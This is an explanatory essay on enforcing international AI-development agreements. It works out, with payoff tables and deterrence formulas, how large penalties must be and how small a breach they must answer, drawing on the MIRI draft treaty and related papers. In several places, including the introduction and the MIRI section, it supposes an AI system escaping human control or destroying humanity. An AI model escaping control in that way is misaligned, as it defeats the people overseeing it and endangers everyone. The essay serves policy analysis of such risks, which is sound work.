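# Enforcing agreements on AI development: how strong penalties must be, and how small a breach they must answer

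## What enforcement adds to verification

An international agreement on AI development would bind states to limit or temporarily halt the building of the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaigners published several drafts in 2025, all of which remain proposals. The drafters fear that fast development could end in catastrophe, for instance if a system escapes human control, and they doubt that any country will slow down alone while its rivals press on. The drafts rely largely on controlling hardware, because building a leading model takes very large numbers of specialised chips. A typical rule is a compute threshold, a limit on computing power above which the parties ban or monitor an activity. It often applies to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which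 set a hard ceiling on training, at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, so the strictest ceiling would have outlawed that year's leading models.

A breach is any departure from the agreed limits, large or small, deliberate or accidental. A laboratory that miscounts its operations and slightly exceeds the limit has committed a breach, and so has a government that builds a secret data centre. Defection is a breach committed on purpose to gain an advantage, which in a race means resuming or speeding up the prohibited work.

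Verification provides information on whether a party is keeping the agreement. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, including satellite imagery, rewards for whistleblowers, records of electricity use and inspections of data centres. Ideally, in their view, these methods detect a breach before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Enforcement makes a breach less beneficial to the violator, by penalising it or stopping it from succeeding. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the same distinction in *Against racing to AGI*.

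Verification and enforcement are easy to confuse because the same equipment often serves both. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into rules that define what the parties commit to, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. Suppose two states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling is the rule. Inspectors, cameras and power meters are the mechanisms. The institution is the body that receives the inspectors' report and decides on a penalty, such as cutting the offender off from new chips. Much of the technical literature covers the mechanisms but not what happens after a violation is discovered. Wasil and colleagues leave the question of how to respond for later research, and Koopmanschap and Barten likewise do not specify what response should follow a detected violation,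 or what that response would need to be an effective deterrent.

### Punishing a breach and preventing it

In this literature, "enforcement" can mean either that the other parties punish a state for breaking the agreement or that someone prevents the breach from succeeding.

Physical prevention is the more concrete of the two. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, every AI chip sits in a monitored facility to which inspectors have continuing access. If monitoring cannot show what a chip is doing, the operator switches it off and the inspectors check that it stays off. As a last resort, the operator shuts down the whole facility, which is practical because one switch can cut power to all the chips on a site. Governments could also halt production of new chips, because only a handful of firms can make the parts. Some designers would go further and build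 the limits into the chips.

Cutting the power to chips stops them from training models, whether or not penalties would deter their owner. But this works only on hardware that the other parties know about and can reach, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a determined state keeping a sizeable data centre hidden. If the state where known hardware is located sends the inspectors home and reconnects the power, the other parties can only punish it. A government can keep physical control of a private company's chips, but when the violator is itself a government, physical control delays the breach and makes it obvious, and what happens next depends on how other governments respond.

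A treaty need not specify punishments. Koremenos (2012), a study of what states leave out of their agreements, contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no punishment provisions, with the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s and after, which set them out in great detail. Koremenos argues that states may omit important provisions by design, so a missing clause is poor evidence that a violator has nothing to fear. Andrew Guzman's book *How International Law Works* (2008), as Thompson summarises it, lists three things a violator may fear: other states may stop cooperating in return, retaliate, or distrust it in future dealings, all of which they can do without a court.

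### Two dilemmas

Whether an agreement needs penalties depends on what each side would do without them. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers a simple way to analyze this. The analyst lists what each side can do, assigns a value (a payoff) to every combination of choices, and looks for stable outcomes, in which no player can do better by changing course alone (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

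Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the method to state a position they go on to reject, namely that it serves a powerful country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Two states each choose between restraint and racing:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
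| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing, so A races. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so A still races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. A signed promise to restrain does not change these payoffs. Sincere trust on both sides would not help either, because A gets more by racing even when it expects B to restrain.

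In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side does best when both show restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end their paper with a payoff table of this kind, in which joint restraint brings each side 5, racing alone brings 3, racing together brings each side 1 and restraining alone brings 0. A state has no reason to race if it expects its rival to show restraint, but it does if it expects its rival to race, because 1 is better than 0. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, and suspicion alone can lead the parties to race. Roussel and colleagues describe the obstacle as each state's fear that it will pause while its rival races on to a risky victory.

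Much of the disagreement over enforcement is about which payoff table fits the real world. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation requires something that changes the payoffs, while in a trust dilemma, reliable information about the other side may be enough.

### How large the penalty must be

Now add a penalty to the first table. Let F be its size, in the same units as the payoffs, and let p be the chance that the other parties detect a breach and punish it. A state that races then expects to lose p times F, written pF. Restraint still brings 3 if the other side restrains and 0 if it races. The payoffs from racing fall:

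| Expected penalty (pF) | Racing alone | Racing when both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Trust dilemma |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Restraint is best whatever the other does |

When pF exceeds 1, racing against a restrained partner brings less than the 3 that restraint would bring, so restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. When pF exceeds 2, racing against a racer brings less than the 0 that restraint would bring, so restraint is best whatever the other side does. When pF is between 1 and 2, the penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which the agreement can hold, but only if each side believes that the other will keep it.

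If a breach has an even chance of detection and punishment, so that p is 0.5, the penalty itself must exceed 2 to pass the lower mark and 4 to pass the higher one. At p = 0.25 the figures double, to 4 and 8. In general terms, with g for the gain from a breach, a penalty deters when

pF > g.

In the table g is 1 against a partner who restrains (4 minus 3) and 2 against one who races (2 minus 0).

These sums are only illustrative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to give weight to the order of the payoffs, not the specific numbers. The order alone doesn't determine how severe a penalty must be. If the lone racer's payoff were 40 instead of 4, the outcomes would rank the same and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but pF would have to exceed 37 for restraint to be the best reply to restraint. Two analysts can therefore agree that states face a prisoner's dilemma and still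 disagree greatly about the penalty needed.

The higher mark also depends on an unstated assumption that a state is penalized for racing even when its rival is racing too. With only two states, nobody would be left to impose the penalty, so a third party or a group of other states would have to do it. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, studied what could sustain an arms control agreement in the harder case, where detection is unreliable and no outside enforcer exists.

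One possible penalty is the partner's own reaction. Suppose A races, and B finds out with probability p and immediately starts racing too. A then gets 2 instead of 4, a penalty of 2, which deters A if p is above 0.5. The threat is believable because B does better by racing than by restraining alone. But B must react quickly. If A has already gained half the difference between 2 and 4 by the time B reacts, the penalty shrinks to 1, and even certain detection leaves A no worse off than if it had kept its word.

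### What better verification can and cannot do

Verification enters the condition through p, the chance that a breach is detected. Better satellites or more inspectors raise p, which lets a milder penalty deter a breach. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, halves the F that deterrence requires. But if F is zero, the product is zero for every value of p, so a state that knows it will be caught but not punished still gets 4 from racing alone.

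The probability p also depends on whether the other parties respond to a breach once it is detected. If inspectors would discover nine breaches in ten, but the other parties would act on only half of those discoveries, p is 0.45. A penalty of 2 then yields an expected loss of 0.9, just short of the 1 required in the table. Further spending on inspection could raise the expected loss to 1 at most, which would leave A indifferent, while a firmer commitment to respond would raise it well above 1.

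Verification can still be useful without formal sanctions. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to restrain itself as long as the other does, and verification can supply the missing evidence of the other's restraint. Even then, the evidence matters because of what a state can do with it, such as resuming its own programme in time. Verification does not help in a prisoner's dilemma where detection changes nobody's behaviour.

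Not every partner responds to the threat of punishment. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) models a state that does not know whether its partner in an arms treaty is a violator, a complier or a "deterrable". Penalties are useful against the deterrable partner, which would cheat if it could do so safely. A complier needs no threat, but it may suffer if a false alarm triggers the response, and the simple condition leaves out that harm.

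### From criminal law to treaties

The reasoning behind the condition is best known from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more utility than the other uses of that person's time and resources. With Y for the income from the offence and U for the value the offender puts on income, the expected utility of offending is

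p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

An offender gains Y from an offence and, with probability p, receives a punishment equivalent to losing F. To someone indifferent to risk, the offence is therefore worth Y − pF. If g is the amount by which Y exceeds what the person could have earned lawfully, the offence is worth less than the lawful alternative when pF exceeds g.

Becker observed that if deterrence were the only aim, society could raise p close to 1 and set the punishment F above the offender's gain. It does not, because police and courts cost money and most punishments hurt people besides the offender. Only the product of p and F matters to a risk-neutral offender, so the cheapest policy in theory is a tiny p with an enormous F. This policy has some appeal for treaties, since inspection is intrusive and threats are easy to make, but it fails for offenders who like risk, because they respond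 more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in F. Two statistical studies that Becker cites, covering seven felonies in the United States, usually found that p had the stronger effect. We don't know whether governments respond the same way.

Arms-control analysts made the central point before Becker. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Ikle considered four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. Other early work concentrated on p. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*,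 modelled an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items from a stock that the other side may have tampered with.

Becker's analysis of punishing criminals applies only imperfectly to states. He could assume a public authority much stronger than any offender, with courts to convict offenders and prisons to hold them. Among states, the punisher is often a rival about as strong as the offender, and may suffer serious harm itself by punishing.

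Some research doubts that treaties need much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, summarize its main claims that states generally keep their agreements, that they do so with little attention to enforcement, and that lapses call for better management more than for penalties. They accept that this description is largely correct but dispute the policy that others draw from it. When a treaty asks little of states, they gain little by breaking it, so g in the condition pF > g is close to zero and almost any penalty, or none, is enough. A record of keeping such treaties is therefore weak evidence about an agreement whose breach might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others.

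## The case for strong penalties that respond to small breaches

A state could gain far more by breaking an agreement to halt advanced AI than by breaking the undemanding treaties that governments usually keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore argue that where a state might build AGI and gain a decisive strategic advantage, enforcement would need to be "very strong, and possibly sensitive to rather small deviations from agreements". Strength here means the size of the penalty, and sensitivity means how small an apparent breach can be and still make the other parties respond. The word "possibly" applies only to sensitivity.

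They treat the point as clear from their earlier discussion and do not argue for it. They note that few concrete enforcement proposals exist, and mention severe economic sanctions as a baseline known from other fields. Readers therefore have to reconstruct the argument. The most natural reconstruction, which is not their own, assumes that the prize for winning is very large, that small steps add up to an advantage, and that nobody can punish the winner.

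### A very large prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the term "decisive strategic advantage" from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). People who favour racing expect AGI to produce such an advantage in stages. AI systems would take over most labour, large numbers of them working together would speed up research and economic growth, and the resulting wealth and technology would bring military superiority. Governments are also drawn to racing because each worries about what a rival would do with that power.

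Suppose a government values a decisive advantage at 1,000, on the same scale as the penalties. The other parties detect and punish a breach with probability p = 0.8, and the penalty F is 50, so the expected penalty pF is 40. Each percentage point that a breach adds to the government's chance of winning is worth 10, so the penalty deters only breaches that add less than 4 points. To deter a breach that adds 10 points, F would have to exceed 125, and to deter one that adds 50 points, it would have to exceed 625.

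The numbers are invented, but their proportions are why the penalty has to be so strong. An expected loss of 40 may be painful by the standards of ordinary diplomacy, but it is only 4 per cent of the prize.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubt that winning the race would bring as large or as likely an advantage as supporters of racing believe. Military strength may continue to depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories cannot produce quickly even with excellent AI designs. Competitors can copy a leading model through its public interface or steal it, since security at AI companies in 2025 was much too weak to stop a determined state. A leader may also lose control of its own systems, in which case no government has the advantage.

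Such doubts reduce the penalty needed for deterrence only in proportion to how much they reduce the value of the prize. If the government thinks there is an even chance that finishing first would bring dominance, the prize is worth 500 to it, and the same penalty deters breaches of up to 8 points instead of 4. A penalty of 50 could deter a breach that added 50 points only if the prize fell to 80.

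### Advantage that accumulates

A government can avoid a strong penalty that applies only to large breaches by committing many small ones. The parties might ignore any breach that seems to add less than two points to the violator's chance of winning, because they don't want a crisis over something minor. The government could then commit ten breaches of one point each without any response, and together these would be worth 100. The parties would have to lower the trigger to prevent this, since raising F from 50 to 5,000 makes no difference if they never impose the penalty.

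If the parties did answer each one-point breach with the same probability of 0.8, the expected penalty of 40 would far exceed the gain of 10, and even a penalty of 13 would be enough. This suggests mild penalties for small breaches and very severe ones for large breaches, but small breaches are usually harder to see. If the chance of detecting a one-point breach and acting on it is only 0.1, deterring it takes a penalty above 100, which is twice the penalty that failed to deter a breach of 4 points or more. Responding to small breaches can therefore require harsher penalties than their size would suggest.

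Small gains are more likely to accumulate under a halt than in an ordinary technology race, where a small lead tends to disappear as competitors catch up. The parties that comply with a halt stand still, so a violator keeps whatever it gains until they discover the breach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there may be no level of capability that gives a state dominance over a rival one level behind. A state may need to be far ahead, for instance at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. Any one small breach would then be less valuable, but a series of them could add up to a decisive lead.

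Research is the clearest example of gradual gain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A state that secretly continued this research at that pace for two years could do with 10^24 FLOP what had previously taken 9 × 10^24, even if no single improvement looked alarming. Progress is sometimes abrupt, though. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

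Instead of setting a low trigger, the parties could deal with accumulating breaches by keeping a running total and responding when it reaches, say, three points. The third breach in the example would then set off the penalty for all three. This would strain diplomacy less than responding to every breach, but it would require equally good verification, because the parties would still have to detect and record each small breach. They would also have to agree on how many points to assign to different kinds of breach, such as a hidden cluster of chips or an unreported training run.

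### A winner whom nobody can punish

The calculations so far assume that a violator suffers the penalty whether or not its breach succeeds. But a state that dominates all others will not submit to their sanctions, so penalties imposed only after the race is over will punish only the violators that lose.

Let V be the value of the prize and q the chance that the breach wins it, for a government that would have no chance otherwise. The violator then faces the penalty only in the 1 − q of cases in which it fails, and deterrence requires

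p(1 − q)F > qV.

With V at 1,000 and p at 0.8, the required penalties are as follows:

| Chance that the breach wins | F must exceed, if winners pay too | F must exceed, if only losers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 4% | 50 | 52 |
| 10% | 125 | 139 |
| 50% | 625 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 1,125 | 11,250 |

The two columns hardly differ for small breaches. As a breach becomes more likely to succeed, the required penalty rises without limit, and past some point states could not impose a large enough one. The other parties must therefore act while the violator can still lose.

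### Acting before breakout

The point at which punishment becomes useless defines a deadline. Breakout time is the time from the start of a breach to an advantage that others can no longer undo, and enforcement works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to take effect < breakout time.

All three terms on the left matter. Suppose breakout takes 26 weeks. If inspectors need 12 weeks to find the breach, governments argue for 6 about what it means, and sanctions need another 6 to take effect, the response comes two weeks before breakout. If the argument lasts a month longer, the response comes too late, even if inspectors found the breach on schedule. Estimates of the real breakout time vary widely, and they largely determine which responses are fast enough to be useful.

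The deadline is another reason to set a low trigger for penalties. If parties wait for unmistakable proof of a bid for dominance, much of the breakout time will have passed before they start deliberating. Responding to an early, minor breach lets them start sooner, although they will know less about what the breach means.

Missing the deadline could also cause the agreement to collapse before anyone wins the race. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that includes Scher and colleagues, describes a state that starts racing because it believes it can finish before others can stop it. The other states will probably try to sabotage the project. If they have their own chips and aren't certain sabotage would work, they may stop complying and start racing too.

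A response that arrives in time may stop the breach as well as punish it, so a smaller penalty can be enough. If the other parties halt the breach with a 50 per cent chance of winning whenever they detect it, and the probability of detection is again 0.8, only the undetected fifth of such breaches can still win. The expected gain falls from 500 to 100, and the penalty needed in addition to halting the breach falls from 625 to 125. This is still two and a half times the penalty in the original example.

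### Payoffs that call for little enforcement

The paper's final payoff table fits poorly with its demand for very strong enforcement. The table describes a trust dilemma, in which a state that defects from joint restraint gets 3 instead of 5. The gain from defecting, g, is therefore negative, and the agreement needs no penalty as long as each side trusts the other. Even if that trust fails, a state gains only 1 by racing when the other side races, so an expected penalty slightly above 1 would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did.

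The table before that sentence doesn't support it either. The paper argues that a decisive advantage is uncertain, so it lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which at that stage equals the payoff from joint restraint. A state would then gain nothing by racing while its partner complies. If these tables describe the real incentives, shared danger is most of what deters states from racing, and severe penalties seem unnecessary.

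Supporters of strong penalties would likely reply that enforcement guards against a party who sees the payoffs differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that verification and enforcement matter especially if defection is more attractive than they have suggested, and they concede that their tables do not represent what current actors believe. A government that thinks it can control AGI may put the lone racer's payoff at 20 instead of 3. Even if it is wrong about the technology, it would expect to gain 15 by defecting from joint restraint, so only an expected penalty above 15 would deter it.

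Scher and colleagues argue explicitly that deterrence should hold even against actors who wrongly regard a recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. The penalty would then have to match the temptation felt by the most optimistic party that could plausibly break out, and the average view of the danger would matter much less. Nobody knows how optimistic that party would be, so the argument supports a margin of safety but doesn't determine its size.

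Some modelling suggests that an accurate view of the danger would not be enough to prevent a race either. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) analyse competition between firms and find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Governments aren't firms, and a treaty might change the market conditions on which this result depends. Still, it undermines the inference that nobody will pursue AGI if its expected value to them is negative. A RAND model of the AGI race, which weighs perceived benefits against perceived risks, also suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

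The reply also has a weakness, because threats are least effective against the party it concerns. A government convinced that it will win, and that winning will put it beyond punishment, is in the bottom row of the table above, where a penalty would have to be more than eleven times the value of the prize. The other parties have to make such a government's breach fail, which depends on noticing it early.

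### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed proposal for responding to small breaches is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, with fifteen articles and commentary. It would halt the development of artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. For the treaty's purposes, they define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would handle the daily work. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

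Their argument for strictness, unlike the one reconstructed above, does not need to assume that a violator would end up dominating the world. Their main fear is that a superintelligence would escape control and kill everyone, including its makers. The logic is still much the same, because if anyone anywhere built one, the result would be irreversible and nobody would be left to impose a penalty. Since nobody can say in advance which step would be fatal, the parties promise to avoid any activity that materially advances toward superintelligence.

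The main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

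An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold undetected, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Between the two thresholds, the treaty's text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, while the commentary describes reporting without approval. Negotiators would have to settle this discrepancy.

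All these limits are well below the level at which anyone expects a decisive advantage. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then close to the state of the art, had used about three times that amount. A run slightly above the limit would produce a system weaker than those already in use. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

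The agreement also restricts research on general training methods that would greatly raise capabilities or cut the computation required, ways of spreading training across many unmonitored sites, AI paradigms other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would classify each activity as banned or controlled. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would remain unrestricted. The argument for these restrictions is that, without them, falling computational requirements would eventually make dangerous training possible on ordinary consumer hardware, and a monitoring regime that people would tolerate could last only a few years.

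A presumption about intent does more than any threshold to make the regime sensitive to small breaches. If a party develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the training limits, the other parties are to assume that it aims at superintelligence. They need not prove this, and the presumption applies equally to a run slightly above the ceiling and one far beyond it. An honest party has some protection, because it can report and halt an excessive run that it discovers within its borders.

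### From a complaint to disruption

Any party may raise a concern about another. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the accuser is not satisfied, the Executive Council can examine the case. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

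The parties can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council approves, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. There can be at most 20 such inspections a year in each party's territory.

These deadlines are short, but the draft sets none for the Council's deliberations. Its consensus rule also gives the United States and China a veto over inspections on their own soil, so the formal procedure is weakest against the two states with the greatest capacity to break out. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services, and by giving both everything the Technical Body learns.

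Even if the Council decided immediately, a complaint followed by an inspection would take about six days. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 1,600 H100-equivalents could reach the 10^24 ceiling in roughly a week, so the parties might learn of a forbidden run only as it ended. That need not be disastrous under this agreement, because the violator's model would be no better than existing ones and still far from the danger level. The low ceiling gives the other parties time to respond, which a ceiling near that level would not.

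If a state has credible evidence that someone is violating the agreement by working toward superintelligence, or is about to, it may respond in steps. It starts with diplomacy, followed by trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. It may then turn to Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures that range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. In an emergency, a state may skip the milder steps.

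A state doesn't need the Council's permission to take Protective Actions. It must explain publicly what it is targeting and under what conditions it will stop, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and the Council reviews it afterwards. The other parties agree not to retaliate against measured actions. This arrangement meets the timing condition because states don't have to wait for the Council, the slowest institution involved, but it leaves each government to judge the evidence for itself. Proportionality is also hard to reconcile with the presumption about intent. A run at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is a trivial excess judged by the model it produces, but a grave threat if other states must assume that its owner is after superintelligence. The draft doesn't specify which view should govern the response.

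The draft also sets no fixed penalties for particular breaches. Its stronger measures are meant to stop the violator and end once the danger has passed, so a state that tried to break the agreement and failed might lose little beyond its chips and the money it had spent. The terms for leaving are stricter than usual in arms control. A state must give twelve months' notice, remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and accept that Protective Actions remain possible after it leaves. Scher and colleagues explain these strict terms by pointing to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite the sanctions that followed.

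## The view that shared danger makes strong penalties unnecessary

Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty on the assumption that some government might restart the race if it thought it could win. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a well-informed government would not want to race unless it expected its rivals to race too. They start from two assumptions made by supporters of racing: the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and put their own survival first. If both are true, they argue, a state would have to survive three dangers to win.

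War is the earliest of these dangers. Nuclear powers deter attack by being able to retaliate, and an advantage over them would be decisive only if it removed that ability. A rival could therefore see a superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

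A state that avoided war could still lose control of its own system. Its lead would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up, but such fast growth would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. In the United States, that could destroy the liberal democracy that supporters of racing want to protect.

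Researchers disagree about whether faster development is more dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may miscalculate. Faster development could therefore make relations more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Even a government that takes such dangers seriously must weigh them against what it could gain by winning the race, and in the RAND model it still has more reason to accelerate.

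### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman weigh them as follows:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The paper's original table lists the column player's payoff first. Anyone who reads it in the usual order will conclude that a state does best to restrain itself even when the other races, which contradicts the paper's description of the game as a trust dilemma.

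Let t be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is then 10t from restraint and 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, from racing, so restraint is better when t is above 1/9. A could therefore think B was very likely cheating and still do better by keeping the agreement. In the final table of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the corresponding payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which gives 5t for restraint and 1 + 2t for racing, so restraint is better when t is above 1/3.

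Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation. They argue that the more joint restraint improves on joint racing, the less confidence each side needs. But the confidence threshold also depends on how much a state suffers by holding back alone, and they say that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If A got −7 instead of 0 for holding back while B raced, the threshold would rise from 1/9 to 1/2, with the payoffs from joint restraint and joint racing unchanged.

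One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples requires much more trust than the table does. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government concerned with its own survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would do the same.

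They would add the risks of war and of a takeover at home, which the example leaves out. If these raised the total risk of building to 50 per cent, the United States would need to be only 50 per cent confident in Chinese restraint. The required confidence would fall to 1/9 only if the United States believed its own project had an 8/9 chance of ending in disaster. The low threshold therefore applies to governments that are already very frightened of the technology.

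A penalty can replace some of this trust. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, an expected penalty of 0.5 on any state that races lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/6, and an expected penalty of 1 removes the need for trust. An expected penalty of 1 would also be enough in Katzke and Futerman's table, because in both tables a state that holds back while the other races gets only 1 less than if it had raced too. In the version where that state gets −7, the penalty would have to be 8.

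### Fear of war as enforcement

Katzke and Futerman doubt that penalties could do this in practice. A government might, for example, publicly pledge restraint and lose credibility if it broke its word. That loss would have to match the stakes to make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival. They argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at risk. If they are right, penalties could not make an agreement hold in a prisoner's dilemma with stakes that high. Weaker penalties might still reduce the trust required, but only slightly if survival is worth thousands of times more than anything the penalty takes away.

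Katzke and Futerman rely on verification instead, because a state that expects others to notice its defection also expects them to defect in response. They think inspectors could check a ban on superintelligence without learning many military secrets, since such a project would look different from most civilian AI work and would not yet be part of the economy. It would also need huge data centres that other states could observe from outside. They concede that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

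They reject the view that an agreement needs very strong enforcement. Their example of that view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. They write that once political leaders understand the danger, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough."

A government that holds back because it fears war is still responding to a penalty, even if no treaty mentions it. Katzke and Futerman also list three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war: its rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think their own chances of winning the race are good enough that they need not attack. Under any of these conditions, fear of war would not deter a state from breaching an agreement. They consider the first two unlikely. The third would be a very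 close race, in which a rival that discovered a breach might start racing again.

### Withdrawal as the penalty

A rival that resumes racing when it detects a breach penalizes the violator by doing so, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. The violator loses the benefits of the agreement and faces all the dangers of a race.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this threat between two major powers. They want to know whether an agreement would last if devices built into AI chips helped the parties to check compliance. The model's starting point is that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side defects, the other eventually finds out and also defects, and one of them wins the race unless it ends in catastrophe. Three quantities decide whether defection pays:

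- V is the value of winning, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- r is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that harms both sides, such as loss of control or a major war.
- q is the chance that the first state to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. The first defector can therefore expect V(1 − r)q and the other side V(1 − r)(1 − q). Neither gains by defecting first as long as

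V(1 − r)q < 1.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set V at 1.5 and r at 10 per cent. The agreement then holds if q is below 74 per cent, so a government would defect only if the odds were at least about three to one in its favour. Aarne and Petrie think verification could detect a breach quickly enough to make such odds very unlikely.

Aarne and Petrie base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because the respondents were allowing for possible international coordination and probably did not count wars caused by competition over AI. Their value of 1.5 for V has less support and is a compromise between two kinds of government. V would be between 2 and 10 for a government that values extra territory and resources in proportion to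 their amount, and close to 1 for one that cares little for anything beyond what it already has.

The choice matters a great deal:

| Value of winning (V) | Risk of catastrophe (r) | The agreement holds if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

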